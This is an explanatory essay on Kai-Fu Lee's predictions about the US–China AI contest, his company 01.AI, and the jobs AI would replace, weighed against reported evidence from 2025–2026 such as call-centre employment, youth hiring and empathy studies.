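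The United States created part of this gap deliberately when it began to restrict sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Wire China reports that by early 2025 ByteDance was training models in Malaysia and Indonesia, and that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei on older machines that the controls did not cover. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, called Chinese companies "remarkably resilient" but said that the workarounds raised their costs, which could help the United States more over time. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the second most powerful chip made by Nvidia, the main American supplier.

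Lee now says the controls "do not work". In remarks collected by CEOInterviews.AI, he says he once thought they might, because training needs so many chips, but that people underestimated how cleverly Chinese engineers would get by with fewer. He adds that Chinese companies raised less than 10 per cent as much money as the American giants and had to train with less than 10 per cent of the compute. This funding gap makes the effect of the controls hard to isolate, because a company without the money could not have bought the chips anyway.

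Whether the controls worked also depends on what they were for. They did not stop Chinese companies from building good models, but they may have raised the cost and helped keep the most capable models American, which is roughly what Goodrich described.

### DeepSeek and the gap in late 2026

In January 2025 The Wire China called China's AI promise "notably underwhelming", at least in systems that generate text and images. It cited an estimate that the Chinese AI sector was a quarter the size of America's and about as big as Britain's. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told a story, which he called apocryphal, of a senior Chinese official phoning Lee to ask why the Americans had come up with ChatGPT if China was supposed to be the AI superpower.

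This verdict soon became outdated. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem at length before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek said it had used far less compute than its American competitors, although the widely quoted cost of under $6 million covered only the final training run of the underlying model, not earlier research and experiments.

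R1 supports part of Lee's argument, because Chinese engineers took a method that others had discovered and quickly made it much cheaper. But DeepSeek benefited little from China's data advantage, because R1 learned largely from problems whose answers a computer could check. Its engineers also saved compute by devising better algorithms, work that Lee had told Fridman a Chinese engineer would spend less time on. China's share of the world's top AI researchers had also grown, from 29 per cent in 2019 to 47 per cent, according to The Wire China.

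By late 2026 the size of the gap depended on the measure. The most capable models were still American. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, reports an interview published that November in which Lee put China's open-weight models six to twelve months behind the biggest American companies' models and called the United States "way ahead" on breakthroughs. A month earlier, Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, also put the lag at months and said that Chinese companies had a tenth of the funds.

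A lag of six to twelve months can matter because the field was moving fast. 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战，靠开源和极致效率* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of an interview Lee gave to Bloomberg, reports him as saying that AI can handle tasks ten times as long as it could a year before. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third as long, and a model twelve months behind can handle tasks a tenth as long. The difference matters little for a customer-service chatbot, but it matters a great deal for a company that wants an AI to carry out a week's engineering.

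Chinese companies led in open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. Lee compares OpenAI and Anthropic to Apple, which sells the best phone at a high price, and the Chinese developers to Google's Android. He says a customer can get the quality of six months ago for a third of the price, and he expects China to reach more people. He has an interest in this comparison because his own company now builds on such models.

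Applications are harder to measure. In January 2025 Lee predicted that China would "shine again in apps" that year. He later told VentureBeat that American companies have an opportunity in AI for businesses, because Chinese businesses are unlikely to start paying for software subscriptions soon, but that China would probably match or pass the United States in consumer uses. According to the essay on QOSHE, the difference between the two countries' best models is already marginal for everyday work such as drafting and translation.

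### Lee's own model company

Lee tested the implementation thesis with his own company, 01.AI, which he founded in Beijing in March 2023. It builds large language models, the text-generating systems behind products like ChatGPT. Lee said he feared that Chinese businesses would fall far behind without such a model. The company had strong engineers and $300 million from Alibaba and others, and Lee said it was worth $1 billion. It also had to make do with Chinese chips, which he called "not fun".

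Lee's company, 01.AI, no longer builds AI models from scratch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure*, writes that it now adapts open-weight models for businesses and plans to list in Hong Kong in 2027. According to Semafor's *Chinese startup founded by AI pioneer eyes potential IPO* (2026), Lee attributed the change to the "DeepSeek moment" and said that only a few companies with practically unlimited resources could afford to build their own models. The change may have started a little earlier, since Alibaba had announced a joint model laboratory with 01.AI before DeepSeek released R1.

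Good engineers and speed did not keep 01.AI among the companies that build models, but they may be enough for its new business, which gets half its work from clients outside China. Lee's thesis is therefore more accurate for companies that use AI than for those that create it.

Lee came close to saying this himself on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's podcast *Machine Learning*, where Mitchell interviewed him. CEOInterviews.AI dates the conversation to 1 December 2025, and the podcast's website lists its release on 4 May 2026. Lee said he was surprised that transformers and scaling "could carry us as far as it did". He advised doctoral students to join a company with enough computers or to "go invent the next thing", which suggests he thought there were still discoveries to make.

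His expectations for AI have risen too, though not consistently. According to a summary of the Mitchell interview, he predicted that AI would do Nobel-worthy work within three or four years. But he said at Peking University's BiMBA business school that AI has no intuitive, creative "right brain" and could never have produced the iPhone or ChatGPT on its own. That claim has become harder to defend since AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures in 2026. He has also said he worries more about people misusing AGI than about machines becoming self-aware.

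### Whether it is a race

Lee never liked the word "race", despite his book's title. In 2018 he told Voices in AI that Chinese and American companies lived in "parallel universes" and that Amazon was a bigger competitor to Google than Baidu was. In November 2026 he told Fortune that Chinese companies exist to make money and are not trying to win a race to AGI. He also denied that their open-weight models were part of a government campaign. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that investors with government ties joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Their involvement makes a purely commercial account incomplete, though it doesn't prove that Beijing directs the companies.

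Several writers in 2026 objected to the idea of a single race on other grounds. The essay on QOSHE distinguishes between the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the worldwide adoption of each country's technology, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not bring a lead in the others, so each country could end up ahead in different fields. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's choice of other goals to the constraints on its industry and to Beijing's priorities.

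*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, focuses more on the effects of the term "arms race". Its contributors warn that talk of an arms race can become self-fulfilling, because governments that expect one give up chances to cooperate. Verity Harding, who directs the project, accepts that countries will compete over AI but thinks the arms-race framing encourages nationalism and sidelines countries such as Britain.

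These arguments are convincing if AI remains a collection of useful technologies, but weaker if it can improve itself. Segal writes that if scaling continues to work, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years, and that systems able to speed up AI research could widen the gap between the leaders and everyone else. A six-month lead might then decide the contest. Lee could set that possibility aside in 2018 because he saw no second breakthrough coming, but someone who expects AI to make Nobel-level discoveries by the end of the decade would find that harder to do.

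## Which jobs Lee said AI would take

Lee told Swisher that AI could not do "two main things": creative work, such as that of scientists, storytellers and artists, and work that depends on human connection and trust. The Recode article that WBUR excerpted quotes him as saying of jobs that need little of either, "All those jobs will be taken by AI." He explained this more fully in a television interview eleven days later.

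### Creativity and compassion

In PBS's *Kai-Fu Lee on the Race for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Lee sorted jobs by how much creativity and compassion they need, which gives four combinations. He described three of them to PBS and the fourth, where AI takes the job outright, to Swisher.

| | Little compassion | Much compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Little creativity | AI takes the job (call-centre agent) | AI does the analysis, a person supplies the warmth (doctor) |
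| Much creativity | A person creates, with AI as a tool (scientist) | AI "doesn't have a chance" and can only help (social worker) |

The doctor and the scientist are Lee's own examples. His book lists customer-service staff among the office workers most at risk and social workers among the safest. Social work fits the last combination because each family needs a different plan and has to trust the social worker who proposes it.

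Lee classed doctors' work as needing little creativity. He expected doctors to overrule the AI's diagnosis at first, then less and less, until the doctor became "mainly the human communication tool". Recode called this role a "human connector" in its headline. Lee told IEEE Spectrum that the change could produce more doctors. Patients would get longer appointments, and the new caregivers could train for four years instead of ten because they would no longer have to memorise symptoms and treatments.

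Lee attributed both limits to AI's need for a goal that engineers can measure, such as fewer bad loans. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody can measure as objectively whether a paranoid patient feels more at ease. For caring work, Lee also argued that many people would refuse a machine even if it did an acceptable job.

Manual work doesn't fit the scheme well. In a 2017 interview with VentureBeat, Lee said construction jobs would be the first to go and that people would redesign plumbing so robots could do the work. A year later he told PBS there would still be plenty of plumbers, because AI can't handle so many different surroundings.

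### About half of all jobs

In the book, as quoted by Strategic Finance, Lee estimates that within fifteen years AI will "technically be able to replace" roughly 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs. According to a review by AI and Faith, he expected actual losses to be lower, but thought that more unemployed people would compete for fewer jobs and so have less power to bargain over pay. He cited a study by the consultancy Bain in which job losses and lower wages together affect 80 per cent of workers.

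Lee told the Council that other estimates ran from 9 to about 46 per cent of jobs over ten or twelve years, and that he leaned towards the top of the range for two reasons. The first was that most studies were based on one robot replacing one cashier, whereas a new kind of company can make a whole occupation unnecessary. If everyone borrowed through an app that decides in two seconds, banks would no longer need loan officers, even though no machine had replaced any individual officer. The second was that the United States and China were both advancing the technology.

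Lee's point about whole industries shows a real gap in studies that go through occupations one by one, though he didn't say how many jobs it added. His point about two countries is weaker, because competition between them may bring the losses sooner but doesn't change which jobs a machine can do.

Much of the range Lee quoted comes from a disagreement about whether to assess whole occupations or the tasks of individual workers. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University rated occupations and put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD, looked at the tasks that workers reported doing and put the figure at 9 per cent, because most people in occupations rated high-risk also did things that a machine could not.

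If software takes over half the work of a call centre with 100 agents and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs only 50 agents. If better service leads customers to call twice as often, the company still needs all 100, who now spend their time on the difficult calls. Displacement, the loss of jobs to machines, therefore depends on demand as well as on how much of the work a machine can do.

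Lee told the Council that AI could take over the 60 per cent of a teacher's job spent on drills, homework and exams, and he expected the teacher to stay on as a mentor. In an essay on the website of Sinovation Ventures, he wrote that AI and robots could do half of our "job tasks" better than we can, which is a much weaker claim than saying they could take half of our jobs.

A machine that can do a whole job may still not be worth buying. Lee said the $300,000 dishwashing machine he described to the Council would pay for itself in a year and a half at a restaurant with five dishwashing staff, which implies that each worker costs $40,000 a year. If each worker earned $8,000 a year, the machine would take seven and a half years to pay for itself, not counting repairs.

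Lee answered that software costs almost nothing to run once it works, so competition would force companies to adopt it. He accepted that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed, but told IEEE Spectrum that they took a century or longer and AI would take a generation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives him some support, reporting that 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. At a steady rate, only about 16 per cent of jobs would be in new professions after fifteen years. Displaced workers can also move into old professions, but new ones have not historically appeared fast enough to replace half of all jobs in that time.

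### Later versions of the forecast

Lee has repeated the forecast many times, and both the share of jobs and the deadline have changed. Ma (2024) reports in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%* that Lee told CNBC in 2017 that AI would probably replace half of human jobs, and later said this would happen within ten years, which is where the 2027 date comes from. Lee also wrote in *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income* that half of all jobs "will disappear in the next decade".

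In the book, Lee gave a timeframe of fifteen years and claimed only that AI would be able to do the work. Reisinger (2019), in *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years*, reported a lower figure for the whole world from a CBS interview. Entrepreneur quotes Lee as adding "whether it is 15 or 25 years" in the same interview.

In March 2024 the editor of Fortune asked Lee whether his 2027 forecast still held, and he called it "uncannily accurate". With a year to go, the forecast is plainly wrong if it means that half of all jobs will have gone. It is easier to defend as a claim about what AI can do. The *Remote Labor Index*, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos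 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its own model.

That is an enormous change in thirteen months, but the 41 per cent is a share of projects, not of freelancers' jobs. Someone still has to find out what the client wants and notice which results are among the other 59 per cent.

Lee raised his forecast again on 2 December 2026. Ganglani (2026), in *Kai-Fu Lee now thinks AI will take far more than 40%*, reports that Lee now considers 40 per cent "a very conservative estimate" because language models and agents arrived faster than he had predicted. Lee said analysis, brainstorming and strategy were most at risk. In 2018 he had told the Council that strategy was one thing AI could not do.

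Other forecasters still disagree widely. The Centre for Future Generations contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI can automate only 5 per cent of jobs, with McKinsey's projection of up to 30 per cent of American working hours by 2030. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one counts jobs and the other counts hours. In a September 2026 report cited by Ganglani, McKinsey expects the American economy to lose about 36 million jobs by 2035 and create 41 million. Lee told VentureBeat in 2017 that AI would bring "a sheer elimination of jobs".

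### Call centres and first jobs

If Lee is right about routine work, call centres should be among the first places to lose jobs. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre employment worldwide was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. At that pace, call centres would lose about a quarter of their jobs in fifteen years, though the decline could easily speed up as chatbots improve.

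The decline has not happened everywhere. The Straits Times (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, November 2026) reports that contact centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Philippine industry association. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. So far this looks more like the book's warning about wages than its warning about mass unemployment.

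Employers can also shrink a workforce by not hiring, which hurts people looking for their first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, August 2026). The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it did not detect a fall in total headcount (*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, October 2026).

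Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the drop.

Lee told The Economic Club of New York (2024) that measurable job losses would begin that year and that the difference would be "very pronounced". The Stanford result gives his prediction some support for young workers, but not for the workforce as a whole. Anthropic's chief executive calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans" in a blog post that Fortune (2026) quotes, but the company's head of economics saw no significant effect on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that disagreement in July in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why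 Anthropic's CEO was wrong*.

### Doctors and comfort

Lee expected AI to take over doctors' analysis and leave doctors to talk with patients. A pilot in Utah does nearly the reverse, with doctors checking an AI's decisions instead of meeting patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

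Acne is a mild case, since few people need much comforting about it and the AI may choose only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. But the pilot suggests another reason to keep people employed, which Lee now gives himself. He told Fortune's conference in December 2026 that AI "can't take accountability", so every consequential task needs a person who answers for it. Such a job may not require creativity or compassion.

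Experiments on empathy have also complicated his view. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers and colleagues (2023) took 195 questions from a public forum and had health professionals rate a doctor's reply and ChatGPT's reply to each, without knowing which was which. They rated 45 per cent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic or very empathetic, against under 5 per cent of the doctors'. This shows that a machine can produce text that sounds caring, but it is weak evidence about consultations, because the doctors were volunteers typing short answers to strangers and the raters weren't the patients.

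A controlled test gave more support to Lee's other argument, that people won't accept care from a machine. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. People rated the advice as less empathetic and less reliable when they thought it came from an AI. They also rated it lower when they thought it came from a doctor working with an AI, the arrangement Lee recommends.

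Lee has been inconsistent about whether people will accept empathy from AI. In February 2024 he told the Economic Club that AI characters "make wonderful friends because they don't lose their patience" and that many children would have them. A month later, in the interview Ma reports, he said people would not accept faked empathy for at least fifty years.

### Scientists and artists

Lee told the Council that AI could not create and would never, for example, invent a new drug or style of painting. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

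The work began with a scientist using a tool, but Lee would badly understate what the tool did if he described it only that way.

Lee's account of training explains the result better than his list of safe jobs does. He had told WBUR that people should choose tasks without a clear right and wrong. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so mathematics was always a subject in which AI could learn from its mistakes. Lee wrongly assumed that creative work could not have a measurable result. He told the Economic Club that he had expected AI to need "five or six more huge breakthroughs" to get as far as it had by 2024.

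AI has affected artists' jobs too, even though pictures have no such test. Lee told the same audience that a Chinese maker of "very ordinary games" cut its staff from 1,300 to 800 in one month by having AI generate all its images. This is his own anecdote about one company. But he had named artists as safe in the episode, and many people with creative job titles evidently make pictures that only have to be good enough.

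### Taxing the rich and paying for care

Lee wanted governments to tax the very rich and use the money to help displaced workers. He told WBUR that some companies might make hundreds of billions of dollars in profit, and that a tax on the top slice would be "fairly easy" to collect. He was confusing a tax on rich people with a tax on companies, which can often move their profits abroad.

The cost of the stipend depends heavily on Lee's forecast of job losses. In 2017 he suggested to VentureBeat perhaps $2,000 a month, with another $1,000 for people who did many "acts of love". McKinsey estimates that 11 million Americans may need to change occupation by 2035, and paying them all $3,000 a month would cost about $400 billion a year. Paying half of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs would cost about $2.9 trillion a year, roughly half of what the federal government collects. Lee would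 reply that AI on that scale creates vast new wealth to tax. He conceded at Fortune's conference that this doesn't help poor countries, which "probably will not have the AI tycoons to tax".

Lee opposes a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. In 2017 he had supported a conditional version (Basic Income Earth Network, 2017), but by the time of the book he preferred what he called a social investment stipend, a government salary for care work, community service and education. In an essay partly reprinted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he dismisses basic income as an "economic painkiller". He argued that people also get meaning from their jobs, and that many who received only money would become depressed.

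Lee also told the Council that society had "brainwashed" people into treating work as the meaning of life. His position is consistent if the stipend is a stopgap until people stop believing this, and he admitted to WBUR that nobody can change what people already believe. Fortune counts 163 American basic income pilots, 41 of them still active, but they can't settle the matter because they give money to people in an economy where most can still find work.

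To run the stipend, officials would have to decide what counts as care and check that people were doing it. Some of the money would go to people who already care for a parent without pay, which may be fair but creates no new work. Ordinary service jobs may not replace the jobs lost to AI either, and Lee asked in a 2017 New York Times essay how many bartenders a society really needs.

In *Give the A.I. Economy a Human Touch*, Lee cites a World Health Organization forecast that the world will be short of 18 million health workers by 2030. That is far fewer than 40 per cent of the world's jobs, which is well over a billion.

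Lee has become less hopeful about retraining. In the same 2020 essay, he praised Amazon for paying up to $12,000 a year towards its hourly workers' degrees. In 2024 he told the Economic Club that four years of retraining was "too altruistic" for most companies, and suggested six months before a layoff. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, reports that only one displaced worker in seven has a direct path to a growing job. Much of the new work is in healthcare, as Lee would expect, and in construction, which he once expected to be automated first.

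Some Chinese economists now share Lee's concern about the transition. Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* summarises a June 2026 front-page article in a Communist Party newspaper, in which Cai Fang calls for much more lifelong training and social protection.

### What investors owe

The Verge's notes on the episode end with the responsibilities of technology's creators and investors. Lee also wrote about this in a Wired essay, *If VCs Aren't Socially Responsible, The Robots Will Win*. In the opening, which WBUR reprints, he recalls chief executives at Davos in 2018 who publicly sympathised with a call for companies to serve a social purpose but privately thought it went against the logic of private enterprise.

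A venture capitalist faces the same pressure, because a fund has to earn a return for its investors. Sinovation was backing automated fast food, which Lee told the Council would mean fewer jobs at McDonald's and Kentucky Fried Chicken. When the Economic Club's interviewer asked in 2024 whether he was optimistic about self-regulation, he said no, because greed would lead companies to rationalise what they did. He did think it could be useful if governments required it and someone measured the results, and that it could also work with watchdogs outside government, like those that had monitored Google's search results when he worked there.

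Lee did not propose a comparable rule for investors there. He told the business leaders in the room that the speed and size of the games company's staff cuts "should appeal to you".
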